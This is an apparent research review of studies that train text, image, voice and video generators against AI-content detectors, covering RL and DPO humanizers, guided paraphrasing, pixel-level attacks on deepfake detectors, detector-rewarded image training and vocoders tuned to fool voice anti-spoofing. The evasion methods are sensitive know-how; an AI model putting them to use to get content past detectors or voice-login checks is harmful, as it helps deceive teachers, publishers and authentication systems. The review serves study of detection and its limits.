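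The effect varied widely. On abstracts of scientific papers, the equivalent RoBERTa detector fell only from 1.00 to 0.99. RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphraser, was the most robust on the news articles. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 93% of AI texts before the attack and 62% afterwards. Human readers performed close to chance both before and after the attack. The team took this as a sign that the text was still coherent but did not measure its quality directly.

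Training the generator to imitate human writing did not make its articles more human in every respect. The team measured features such as word length, punctuation and the share of nouns. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overall separation between human and AI articles was 0.763 before training and 0.764 afterwards. When the team chose training pairs that differed most on the ten most revealing features, the separation fell to 0.714, but most detectors were harder to fool.

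In two of the paraphrasing studies, training on human examples alone got most texts past some detectors, and adding a detector's score helped most where examples alone had failed. David and Gervais trained one paraphraser only on examples, and 82% of its texts got past GPTZero but only 18% got past Originality. When they trained a paraphraser with Originality's score, the figures were 84% and 94%. Before DPO, 83% of MASH's essays but only 9% of its news articles got past the RoBERTa detectors. DPO raised these figures to 95% and 73%. This comparison understates the detector's contribution, because the detector had already helped to choose MASH's examples.

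### The studies compared

| Study | Detector in the reward | Access to the detector | Main result | Cost in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicks and colleagues, stories | Originality | Scores | Share caught at 1% FPR fell from 89% to 23% | Not measured for the stories; readers of other text preferred the untrained model |
| Pedrotti and colleagues | None | None | Binoculars' F1 on news fell from 0.99 to 0.33 | Not measured directly |
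| David and Gervais | One of six, four of them commercial | Scores | Originality's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.80 | Occasional changes of meaning |
| Wang and colleagues | Fast-DetectGPT | Scores | Its AUROC on Llama 3 fell from 0.99 to 0.77 | Slightly lower text scores, slower writing |
| Gu and colleagues | One of five, two of them commercial | Scores or yes/no verdicts | 92% of texts passed on average | Poor prose until GPT-5 polished it |
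| Ranganath and Ramesh | OpenAI's 2019 detector and Fast-DetectGPT | Scores | Average share caught at 1% FPR fell from 45% to 2.4% | Large loss of meaning and quality |

### The advice against detectors

Nicks and colleagues advise against continuing to use AI-text detectors. They argue that reliable detection may be impossible in practice because an attacker can train against any new detector in the same way. Their experiments support part of this argument by showing that someone who can get scores from a detector can train a model to evade it for a few hundred dollars. That person can then share the model with people who could not have trained it themselves.

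The team did not update a detector and attack it again, so the experiments do not show that every new detector would fail as badly. Detectors may also still be useful against people who don't try to evade them, since Originality caught 89% of the stories from the untrained Zephyr.

The advice also treats missed AI texts and false accusations as one problem, although an attack affects them differently. Suppose half the stories handed in at a school come from the twice-trained Zephyr and half from students. At 1% FPR, Originality would miss 77% of the AI stories, so a low score would be weak evidence that a student wrote the story. But about 96% of the stories it flagged would be AI-written. If the AI texts came from StealthRL instead, and the school used Binoculars as Ranganath and Ramesh ran it, the detector would catch 0.2% of the AI texts and wrongly flag 1% of the human ones, so five out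 of six flagged texts would be students' own work.

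## Whether evasion carries over to other detectors

A generator that beats one detector may write more like a person, or may only exploit a weakness that several detectors share. Tests on detectors that work in unrelated ways help show which is true. Nicks and colleagues' generators and Ranganath and Ramesh's StealthRL paraphraser beat some detectors not used in the reward, but several of those were weak even before the attack.

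### Training on a surrogate

An attacker who can't reach the real detector can train against a surrogate and hope the two behave alike. Entrants face this problem in the Voight-Kampff task, a competition at the European conference CLEF. They submit generated texts, and the organisers run them through detectors the entrants have not seen. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) describe their entry, SHADE, in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*.

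Their surrogate was a smaller version of mdok, one of the best detectors in a 2025 contest. It had an F1 score of 99% on that contest's validation data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using 1 minus the surrogate's score as the reward. The surrogate classified one of 66 test texts (1.5%) as human-written before this training and 65 (98.5%) afterwards.

Some of that success came from selection. For each prompt, the software generated up to ten texts with the model and stopped when one scored below 0.2 on the surrogate. With a single attempt, only 39 of the 66 texts (59.1%) passed. The results also depended on the KL penalty. Without one, the model repeated the same tokens, and with twice the best penalty, 80.3% of the texts passed.

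Training also changed the writing:

| Measure | Untrained model | SHADE |
|---|---|---|
| Words per text | 551 | 374 |
| Different words, as a share of all words | 0.478 | 0.414 |
| Reading ease (higher is simpler) | 41.9 | 52.7 |
| Repeated word pairs | 0.138 | 0.223 |
| Repeated three-word sequences | 0.043 | 0.106 |

Shorter texts usually have a higher share of distinct words, so the loss of variety is larger than it looks. Repetition alone does not explain the evasion, because the model with the larger penalty repeated itself more and evaded less. Tommasel and Rodriguez compared SHADE's writing with the untrained model's, not with people's, so some of the simpler writing may be closer to what people write.

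SHADE came sixth in the competition, one place ahead of the team's second entry, for which they had trained only a small set of added weights. The surrogate had passed 80.3% of the second entry's texts, 18 percentage points fewer than SHADE's, but the organisers' mean scores were close, at 0.320 for SHADE and 0.338 for the second entry (lower is better). Most of SHADE's advantage therefore disappeared on unfamiliar detectors. SHADE may still have evaded them much better than ordinary Llama text would have, but the paper gives no competition score for the untrained model.

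### A style that survives the attack

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, looked for traces that such training leaves. Their main detector, StyleDetect, uses a neural network trained to give similar embeddings to texts by the same author, whatever the subject. StyleDetect compares a new text with 100 examples of a language model's writing, and a close match suggests that the model wrote it.

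The team used DPO, as Nicks and colleagues had, to train three chat models to write Reddit comments that evade a chosen detector. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Detector | No attack | After training against Fast-DetectGPT | After training against StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Binoculars | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| StyleDetect | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

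Evasion carried over fully from Fast-DetectGPT to Binoculars, which also measures predictability, but hardly at all to StyleDetect. Even training directly against StyleDetect barely affected it. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a single human style, which means a reward for sounding less like a machine gives the generator no particular author to imitate. Another possibility is that the two texts in each training pair had nearly the same style, which would leave DPO little to learn from.

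StyleDetect had an advantage over the other detectors because its 100 examples came from the original version of the model under attack. But a control detector that used the same examples and compared meaning instead of style had an AUROC of only 0.67 before the attack, so the examples alone did not explain StyleDetect's result. StyleDetect also remained effective when its examples came from other language models.

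The team then built a paraphraser that imitates a particular person's writing when given 16 of that person's texts. They used DPO to train it to evade a detector that had been trained on the paraphraser's earlier output. Single texts from this paraphraser evaded all nine detectors in the study, including three versions of StyleDetect.

Evasion worked less well when the detector could average scores across several texts from the same source. Averaging cancels out much of the variation between individual texts but leaves any consistent difference from human writing. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and AI texts score half a standard deviation above human ones. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would catch about 3% of single AI texts. If it averaged 25 independent texts from each source, it would catch about 57% of the AI sources.

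On Reddit, Rivera Soto and colleagues needed about five samples to detect the generator trained against Fast-DetectGPT at false positive rates of up to 1%. The style-imitating paraphraser remained hard to detect with up to about 50 samples. On blogs, which the paraphraser had not been trained on, five samples were enough to detect it.

The defence is useful only to someone who has several texts from the same source. A teacher may have a year's essays by each student, but an editor may have only one submission from a stranger. If a student used AI for only some essays, the others would also dilute the average.

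### One detector as a guide

Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, found much broader transfer without training a generator. As a language model paraphrases a text, a detector scores the paraphrase so far with each likely next token added, and their software keeps the token whose score is most human-like. The table shows results on 2,000 AI texts per detector, with OpenAI's larger 2019 detector guiding the paraphrasing.

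| Detector | Caught at 1% FPR, no attack | After ordinary paraphrasing | After guided paraphrasing | AUROC, no attack → guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's larger detector (the guide) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.789 → 0.147 |
| OpenAI's smaller detector | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.745 → 0.323 |
| MAGE's detector | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% | 0.975 → 0.769 |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% | 0.767 → 0.768 |
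| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% | 0.666 → 0.338 |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.726 → 0.400 |
| First watermark check | 100.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 1.000 → 0.769 |
| Second watermark check | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% | 1.000 → 0.827 |

With each of the four guides the team tried, all eight detectors caught a smaller share of the texts. The average relative drop was between 81% and 88%, compared with 30% for ordinary paraphrasing. Text quality was only slightly lower, with GPT-4o rating the paraphrases in the table 4.48 out of 5, compared with 4.75 for ordinary ones.

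Only part of this evasion transferred from the guide detector. Ordinary paraphrasing had already removed much of the watermark signal, because any paraphrase replaces words that carry it. RADAR's result also depends on the measure. It detected fewer AI texts at a 1% false positive rate, but its AUROC did not change. When the guide was MAGE's detector or OpenAI's smaller one, RADAR's AUROC rose above 0.80.

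Cheng and colleagues suggest, as Nicks and colleagues did, that good detectors all learn roughly the same patterns of human writing. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the detector that worked best as a guide caught only 16% of the AI texts before any attack. Guidance may work partly by making the model choose less predictable words. The guided paraphrases averaged a perplexity of 14.3, close to the 15.0 of human texts, while ordinary paraphrases averaged 9.3. But the original AI texts averaged 14.9, so average perplexity cannot be the whole explanation.

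### Current detectors and ordinary humanizers

Those experiments used research detectors, while many schools and publishers use commercial ones. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram 4, a commercial detector, with EditLens-3B, whose weights are public. Across 19 tests on texts written entirely by people or entirely by AI, Pangram 4 caught 97.3% of the AI texts at a false positive rate of 0.3%, and EditLens-3B caught 81.8% at a false positive rate of 0.2%. Humanizers and other attacks lowered Pangram 4's detection rate by an average of 4.9 percentage points.

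The researchers, from the University of Maryland, Google DeepMind and Simon Fraser University, are not fully independent of either detector. Pangram gave them research credits, and they used its verdicts as training labels for their own detectors. One of them, Jenna Russell, also co-wrote Pangram 4's technical report, and another, Mohit Iyyer, co-wrote the paper that introduced EditLens.

The paper describes no humanizer trained against Pangram 4 or EditLens. One of its attacks is DIPPER, a 2023 paraphraser that learned from examples instead of a detector's scores, and Pangram 4 caught 95.1% of the student essays that DIPPER had rewritten. Results like these measure how well a detector catches text from ordinary humanizers, but not how well it would catch text from one trained with the detector's scores as a reward.

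Other tests of Pangram gave very different results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram missed more than 96% of AI texts after commercial humanizing. The two papers may have used different humanizers and different versions of Pangram. The choice of humanizer can matter a great deal. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) show this in *Humanized but Still True?* with October 2026 results from a public leaderboard, where seven commercial detectors gave one humanizer's output an average human probability of 0.96 and another's only 0.13.

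No published study appears to have trained a generator against Pangram 4, though Gu and colleagues (2026) trained against other commercial detectors. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest test for Pangram, though an indirect one. It ran the released StealthRL paraphraser against GPTZero and Pangram, neither of which had been in the paraphraser's reward. The paraphraser offered no meaningful trade-off between preserving a text's meaning and being classified as human by either detector.

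The same paper found that both commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, often miss text from base models, which have had no training as assistants. When the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model continued human-written openings, GPTZero and Pangram rated its text 96.7% and 98.8% likely to be human on average, compared with 30.3% and 17.1% for the assistant version. Xu and colleagues conclude that these detectors mostly respond to traces of assistant training. In a later test, reported in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026), Pangram 4's detection rate fell from 77% to 24% on text built largely from a base model's output. A humanizer can therefore evade Pangram without having been trained against Pangram or any other detector.

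Some newer detectors try to measure a text's content instead of its wording. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Triospect* that humanizers change wording more than content, so their system has a language model restate the main ideas in plain terms and scores both the restatement and the original. On humanized text, it improves on a strong baseline by 22.3% in AUROC. Rajendhran and colleagues train a detector on outlines alone. It caught 91.1% of fully AI-written texts at 0.6% FPR, and attacks lowered its detection rate by an average of 6.4 points. But it mainly detects whether AI planned the text, so it usually passes AI prose that follows a person's detailed plan. Neither team trained a generator against its own detector, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could learn to change the content too.

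### Errors that humanizers introduce

A humanized text can pass every detector and still be useless if its facts are wrong. Wang and colleagues compared AI texts with rewrites by the 11 commercial humanizers on the leaderboard. Depending on the tool, the rewrites changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained one. Many of the quoted phrases were sample wordings or terms rather than reported speech, so changing them did not necessarily make the text false. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%.

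The samples had only 20 eligible texts for each tool, and the counts come from an automatic checker. A second AI system audited 31 of the checker's alarms and agreed with 26, but no person checked them.

Evasion does not seem to require these errors. The humanizer whose output the commercial detectors rated most human altered details in 13 of its 20 texts, and the one rated least human did so in 11. Across all 11 tools, the correlation between fidelity and evasion was −0.46, but the uncertainty range (−0.65 to 0.08) included zero.

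The audit also tested Jev, a commercial judge model that other researchers had used to score harm, as an AI-text detector. Jev gave an average AI probability of 0.86 to the output of the humanizer that had a human probability of 0.96. This suggests the humanizer had found a weakness shared by the seven commercial detectors and had not removed every sign of AI writing. The evidence is weak because the leaderboard has no human texts for comparison, and in a separate test Jev labelled 24% of human-written US government texts as AI.

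### When someone alters the human text too

Most of these experiments alter only the AI texts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) object that people also edit, paraphrase and reformat their own writing. They applied the same changes to human and AI texts in two public collections and tested nine detectors. The table shows their results for Binoculars on one collection.

| Change to the text | AUROC, only AI text changed | AUROC, both changed | Changed AI texts caught | Changed human texts flagged |
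|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 | 74% | 1% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.93 | 0.81 | 68% | 14% |
| Swapping in synonyms | 0.67 | 0.80 | 30% | under 1% |
| Inserting invisible characters | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |

Paraphrasing and invisible characters make both human and AI text look more machine-written to Binoculars, so they appear to help it when only the AI text is altered. Across detectors and attacks, 39 of 162 combinations showed a gain in AUROC when only the AI text was altered, and none showed a significant gain when the human text was altered too. In the worst cases, a detector with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate flagged every altered human text. Removing the invisible characters restored normal performance, but no similar fix exists for synonyms.

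Replacing words with synonyms also moves human text towards the human end of the scale, so Binoculars' AUROC falls only to 0.80 when both human and AI text are altered, compared with 0.67 when only AI text is. An evaluation that alters only AI text can therefore exaggerate an attack's success as well as hide its side effects.

The share of AI texts caught is the same in either kind of test, because the threshold comes from unaltered human text. The drops that Cheng and colleagues and Ranganath and Ramesh report at a 1% false positive rate therefore still hold. Their experiments don't measure how often the same detectors would flag human writing that its author had run through a paraphraser. Shill and Nandi did not test generators trained to evade detection, so nobody knows how far those attacks would change the false positive rate.

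### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from which detectors the researchers held out. Evasion learned against Fast-DetectGPT carried over to the closely related Binoculars, but not to StyleDetect. StealthRL offers the most useful comparison because it tested the same generator against different detectors. The generator got past Binoculars and MAGE's detector, but gained no useful advantage against GPTZero or Pangram. A blind spot shared by some detectors would explain this pattern better than a generator that has learned to write like a person.

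The attacks also search in different ways. SHADE trained one set of weights for every prompt, which let it converge on a single short, simple style that its surrogate missed. Guided paraphrasing does not change the weights. It starts a new search for each text and follows a source text, so it may have less room for such shortcuts. Testing both attacks on the same detectors would show whether this difference affects how well evasion carries over.

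The studies measure transfer against different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared detection with and without an attack, so a fall from 12.4% to 4.4% counts as a 64% reduction even though the detector already missed most AI texts without the attack. The Voight-Kampff organisers ranked attacks against one another, so an attack that evaded most of the unseen detectors could still come sixth if five others did better.

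## Image, video and voice generators trained against detectors

An attacker can get a fake picture past a detector by altering the finished picture, or by training the generator so that everything it produces scores as real. The attacker has to alter each picture separately but trains the generator only once. Training may also make the pictures more realistic. If the detector responds to badly drawn hands, the generator may learn to draw better ones, whereas altering a few pixels can fool the detector without improving the hands.

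### Why gradients help more with images

An image is a grid of brightness values which, unlike words, can change by small amounts. Anyone who has a neural detector's weights can use one calculation to find how much its score would change if each value in the image rose slightly. These numbers are called the gradient.

Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a detector's output. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, counting red, green and blue separately. Suppose that moving each value by one level out of 256, in the right direction, lowers the detector's log-odds that the image is fake by 0.0001. If the effects simply add together, changing every value lowers the log-odds by about 15. A detector that had put the chance of the image being fake at 99.9% would then put it at 0.03%, and no viewer would see a difference.

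The calculation can also continue backwards into the generator. Each pixel depends smoothly on the generator's weights, so

effect of a weight on the score = Σ (effect of the weight on a pixel × effect of that pixel on the score)

where the sum runs over all the pixel values. Training then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the score. This is how a GAN's generator learns from its discriminator, which, as Mirsky and Lee (2020) explain in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, has no further use once training ends. A published neural detector can take the discriminator's place in the same calculation. In a language model the chain breaks where the software picks a word, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the chosen word the same.

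This method requires a copy of the detector. An attacker who sees only scores can still use RL, as with text. RL also suits diffusion models, since computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory.

### Altering finished images

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, showed that small changes to an image are enough to fool a detector. Their main target was a detector that other researchers had just published. It was trained on 720,000 images, half of them made by the GAN ProGAN, and it also recognised images from ten generators that were not in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.97 and stayed at or above 0.94 when the images were blurred or compressed.

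| What the attacker changed | Access to the detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest-order bit of each pixel | Weights | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| A small visible patch, the same for every image | Weights | 0.97 | 0.085 |
| One of the generator's inputs, the same for every image | Weights | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Lowest-order bits, chosen with a surrogate detector | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

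In all four cases, the detector usually rated the altered fakes as more real than real photographs. Flipping a lowest-order bit changes a brightness value by one level. Half of the fakes passed when the attack flipped these bits in 1% of the pixels, and nearly all passed at 11%. The attack took less than a tenth of a second per image. The patch covered 1% of the picture, and the attacker could paste it onto any new fake without further calculation.

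The attack without access to the detector is the most realistic, because a social network doesn't have to publish its detector. Carlini and Farid trained a surrogate detector that was clearly worse than the target, with an AUROC of 0.85. They altered images until the surrogate misclassified them, then tested the same images on the target. Both detectors were trained on ProGAN images, so the result applies best to an attacker who knows roughly how the target was trained.

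The detector was unusually easy to fool, requiring changes at least ten times smaller than those needed to fool a similar network that recognises everyday objects. When Carlini and Farid averaged the changes over 2,000 images, they saw a regular grid that matched the 8-by-8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the detector had learned an incidental compression pattern in its training images. An attacker can exploit such a pattern without learning anything about making a convincing face.

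Many attackers would not need these methods. Someone who wants a photograph for a fake profile can use almost any face, so if a detector catches 90% of fakes, about ten uploads should be enough to get one through. Carlini and Farid also point out that a forger who can study the detector first has the advantage over hours or days, but that it shifts over months or years to the detector's owner, who can learn the forger's method and find the old fakes. By then, most of the people who would see a fake post have already seen it.

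### From one image to the whole generator

The attack on the generator's input lies between the two methods. StyleGAN, the face generator in that test, takes one input for broad attributes such as pose and hair length and another for fine ones such as freckles. Carlini and Farid searched for a single value of the fine input that made the detector misclassify faces whatever the broad input was. Faces generated with that value tended to pass the detector and looked as realistic as before. The generator's weights stayed the same, but the attacker gave up variety in the fine details.

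Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020), in *What makes fake images detectable?*, fine-tuned the weights of a ProGAN face generator to fool both its usual discriminator, which kept the faces realistic, and a separate, frozen classifier that scored faces as real or fake. The faces looked much the same afterwards, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to below 65%. The test used equal numbers of real and fake faces, so if the classifier still labelled all the real ones correctly, it missed more than 70% of the fakes.

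A measure that does not depend on a fixed threshold fell less, so many of the new fakes must still have scored as more suspicious than real photographs, but too low to be labeled fake. As with David and Gervais's paraphraser, moving the threshold would have recovered part of the loss.

Chai and colleagues then trained a new classifier on images from the tuned generator, and detection accuracy recovered. Its patch-by-patch scores showed that it relied less on backgrounds and more on the face. The generator had apparently learned to hide artifacts in plain areas, where this is easiest, but it still left detectable ones in finely textured areas such as hair. They did not tune the generator again to fool the new classifier, so the experiment covers only one round of adaptation on each side.

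### RealGen: detectors as a reward for better pictures

In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used published detectors as rewards to make generated pictures more realistic. Image generators often produce people with overly smooth skin and an oily shine. Other developers had tried to correct this by training with models of human preference, but people tend to prefer attractive pictures, and a realistic snapshot may be dull. Ye and colleagues reasoned that a more realistic picture should be harder for a detector to recognise as fake.

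The generator is rewarded for fooling two detectors. Forensic-Chat, a language model that accepts images, detects visible flaws such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural background blur. The reward from Forensic-Chat is the probability it assigns to the answer "real" as opposed to "fake". OmniAID detects traces in the image's noise and frequencies that people can't see, and the reward is 1 minus the probability it assigns to the image being fake. A third reward, from Long-CLIP, measures how well the image matches the prompt, which discourages the generator from ignoring the prompt.

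The three scores have different ranges, so the software applies GRPO's standardisation to each one separately and then adds the results. If OmniAID gives four images "real" scores of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23, the best image gets 1.34 from OmniAID's part of the sum, the same as it would if the scores were 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. OmniAID can therefore affect the training even when it rates every image as probably fake.

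RealGen uses GRPO to train both a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which rewrites the user's prompt, and an open-weight diffusion model, FLUX.1-dev, which generates the image. The team first trained the rewriter with the diffusion model frozen. The rewriter learned to add detail to the scene, include natural imperfections and mention the kind of camera. The team then froze the rewriter and trained the diffusion model. Because the detectors had learned from finished images and misjudged noisy, half-finished ones, the team scored only finished images and added randomness during only a few denoising steps. RL training took about 230 steps in total on eight high-end GPUs.

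The table shows results on prompts taken from the captions of 1,000 real photographs. The detector scores are average probabilities that an image is real, in percent.

| Measure | Role | FLUX.1-dev | RealGen without rewriting | RealGen with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | In the reward | 40.91 | 70.59 | 80.84 |
| OmniAID | In the reward | 21.32 | 37.85 | 47.20 |
| Effort | Held out | 14.85 | 31.71 | 38.35 |
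| GPT-5, prompted to look for flaws | Held out | 43.03 | 92.79 | 96.73 |
| Wins against real photographs, judged by GPT-5 | Held out | 12.61% | 43.41% | 50.15% |
| Match with the prompt | In the reward | 86.33 | 86.80 | 87.69 |

The average "real" score from Effort, a detector not used in the reward, also more than doubled, to 31.71. That score still indicated "fake" for most images, as did the score from OmniAID, which the generator had trained against. The paper's main table has no scores for the real photographs, so it does not show how much lower the generated images score.

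To test whether retraining on any reward would make FLUX.1-dev's pictures look less typical of AI, the team trained it on two models of human preference instead of the detector. Its win rate against real photographs rose to 22.96% and 19.12%, but Effort's score fell to 12.75 and 11.46, and only the detector reward raised both measures.

The evidence for improved realism comes mainly from GPT-5, which both gave the score of 92.79 and judged the comparisons with real photographs, so the two results are not independent. Ye and colleagues left their human evaluations to a supplement. GPT-5's judgments also differ from Effort's scores for other generators. Google's Nano Banana won 42.17% of its comparisons with real photographs, almost as many as RealGen without rewriting, yet Effort gave it 11.74, a lower score than FLUX.1-dev received. Scores also differ between detectors. Of the 13 other generators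 in the table, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 had the highest score from Forensic-Chat and the lowest from Effort. A detector's score therefore depends partly on which generators' traits it can recognize, and a higher score does not necessarily mean a more realistic picture.

RealGen comes closer than any of the text attacks to using published detectors as a full discriminator, because training against them seems to have improved its output as well as making it harder to identify as AI-generated. The RealGen team includes some of the developers of these detectors, Forensic-Chat, OmniAID and Effort.

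Other developers are building similar rewards without an AI-image detector. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* describes one that uses a general vision-language model. The model is asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the relative probability that it answers "no". Forensic-Chat's reward works in nearly the same way and is built from a model of the same family. Where a general model can do this job, withholding a detector would do little to hinder a developer.

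### Voices

Voice-login services use anti-spoofing systems, detectors that reject synthetic speech and replayed recordings. Researchers have trained speech generators against such systems for almost a decade. *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) describes an early method that added an anti-spoofing system's loss to a speech generator's normal training loss. The generator learned to fool the system, and its speech also sounded better.

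Saito, Takamichi and Saruwatari (2017) turned the idea into a full GAN in *Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis Incorporating Generative Adversarial Networks*. Speech generators then produced over-smoothed sound, with less variation than a real voice. Training to minimise average error encourages this, because output close to the average is rarely very wrong. The researchers added a loss that penalised speech a discriminator could tell from a recording, and they updated the discriminator and the generator in turn. They wanted natural speech, but noted that their discriminator was in effect an anti-spoofing system and that features from anti-spoofing research could improve it. Two years later, *Spoofing Speaker Verification Systems with Deep Multi-speaker Text-to-speech Synthesis* (2019) reported that anti-spoofing systems whose structure was public were vulnerable to a GAN-trained speech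 generator.

The most detailed recent test comes from Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*. Their speech generator works in two steps. An acoustic model turns text into a spectrogram, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound. They left the acoustic model alone and fine-tuned only the vocoder, BigVGAN, with

loss = the vocoder's usual loss + λ × (−log(1 − s))

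where s is the detector's probability that the recording is synthetic and λ sets the weight of the detector's part. The usual loss keeps the speech clear, much as a KL penalty keeps a text generator close to its original behaviour. The detectors stayed frozen, and their gradients passed back through the sound wave into the vocoder's weights. The finished vocoder runs as fast as the original and no longer needs a detector.

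The table gives equal error rates. A detector's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Original vocoder | Trained against RawNet2 | Trained against RawNet2 and TSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 5.8% | 39.05% | 43.87% |
| TSSD | 3.40% | 38.33% | 43.31% |
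| AASIST (always held out) | 0.85% | 21.09% | 23.26% |

Training the generator against RawNet2 alone raised TSSD's error rate almost as much as RawNet2's. After the generator was trained against both detectors, RawNet2 flagged 7% of the synthetic recordings and 5% of the real ones, which is hardly better than flagging at random. AASIST performed better, but its error rate still rose more than twentyfold.

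Cui and colleagues trained all three detectors themselves, on real speech and the original vocoder's output. This explains the very low error rates at the start. It also makes the transfer to AASIST less impressive, because AASIST has a different design but was trained on the same data. The experiment does not show whether the tuned vocoder would get past a commercial detector trained on dozens of speech generators.

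As with RealGen, the output seems to have improved. Fréchet audio distance, which measures how far generated speech is from real recordings, fell from 31.25 to 22.95 with one detector and to 17.81 with two. Twenty expert listeners also rated the tuned vocoders' speech as more realistic than the original vocoder's. Cui and colleagues suggest that the detectors rely on small flaws that listeners also dislike.

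The detectors had been trained on this generator's own output, as an ideal detector would be, and this may have helped. A published detector will seldom match an attacker's generator so well, so training against one might improve evasion without improving sound quality. Part of the improvement in sound quality could also come from the extra training, because the comparison did not include a vocoder fine-tuned for equally long without a detector. The tests covered only one speech generator and did not include telephone lines, which distort a voice and may remove some of the traces that detectors rely on.

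### Face swaps and other video

There is much less evidence for video. Adversarial training is already common in face-swap software, but developers usually use their own discriminator. According to *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025), the widely used open-source program DeepFaceLab includes adversarially trained networks, and SimSwap, another open-source tool, uses its discriminator's internal features to make swapped faces match their targets more closely.

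Training a generator against its own discriminator can help it evade someone else's detector. *Seeing is Living?* (2022) added adversarial training to a face-animation model and found that this raised its success rate against one identity-checking service's deepfake check from 33% to 46%. The training did not use the service's detector, so the gain came from faces that were harder to tell from real ones in general.

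The closest example to a face-swap generator trained for evasion is a network that retouches finished fakes. In *Anti-Forensics for Face Swapping Videos via Adversarial Training*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a GAN to process face-swapped videos, with extra components to protect visual quality. They report that the results fooled both detection algorithms and human viewers. Liu and colleagues, whose own network removes traces of forgery from fake faces, say the method re-synthesises the images so that fake faces become statistically closer to real ones. They expect attacks that target one kind of feature to work poorly against detectors that combine several. With both networks, the attacker trains once but still has to process every fake, so they fall somewhere between altering one image and training a generator.

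For video made entirely by AI, the rewards so far come from detectors built for related tasks. *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (2026) trained a video generator with GRPO, using models that find people in images to score whether the people in its videos looked plausible. A person with three arms may confuse those models, so their scores are useful for the same purpose as an AI-video detector's, although they do not judge whether AI made a video.

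*Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs* (Fu et al., 2025) presents a dataset that is useful for both video generation and detection. People marked about 4,300 visible signs of fakery in 3,300 generated videos, showing where each one appeared and explaining it in words. The paper proposes using these annotations as a training signal for better video generators. *Preserving Forgery Artifacts* (2026) used the same dataset to test a video detector, which correctly classified 97.2% of the videos, including 96.3% of the fakes and 98.2% of the real ones. The fakes came from seven recent generators that were absent from the detector's training.

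That is far better than Effort's record on RealGen's pictures might suggest, but the seven generators had not been trained against the detector. The face generator and the vocoder were just as easy to detect before they were trained against detectors. Chai and colleagues' classifier recognised every fake face, and AASIST had an error rate below 1% on the vocoder's audio.

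## What happens when the detector is retrained

When a generator learns to get past a frozen detector, the detector's owner can collect the outputs that got through, label them as AI-made and retrain the detector on them. The attacker can then train against the new version, and the cycle repeats. If the owner runs the attack in-house against a content detector, nobody has to label the outputs by hand, because they are all AI-made. For a chatbot or a harm classifier, someone still has to judge whether a reply was actually harmful.

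Retraining the detector also gives a clue to what the generator had learned. If the generator matched human writing exactly, a new detector could not tell the two apart, and training on the generator's outputs would only teach it to flag human writing. When detection recovers, as it did when Chai and colleagues trained a new classifier on outputs from their tuned face generator, the generator must have left traces that the old detector missed.

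### A text detector trained with its own attacker

*RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) applied the whole loop to text. A paraphraser rewrote AI text, and its reward was the detector's probability that a person had written the result. The detector then trained on human texts, the original AI texts and the new paraphrases. Training alternated between the two models until the detector stopped improving on a separate set of texts.

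The table gives AUROC averaged over eight generators and four collections of text. GPT-3.5 Turbo had no part in the training.

| Detector | Original AI text | Rewritten by RADAR's paraphraser | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Word-rank test | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| Entropy test (the model's uncertainty at each word) | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

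RADAR was the only detector that did well on all three kinds of text. It was slightly worse than the best alternatives on text that had not been rewritten, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a trade-off between detecting original and rewritten text. The trade-off may be partly avoidable, since for one generator, giving AI texts a little more weight in the detector's training raised AUROC on both by about 0.03.

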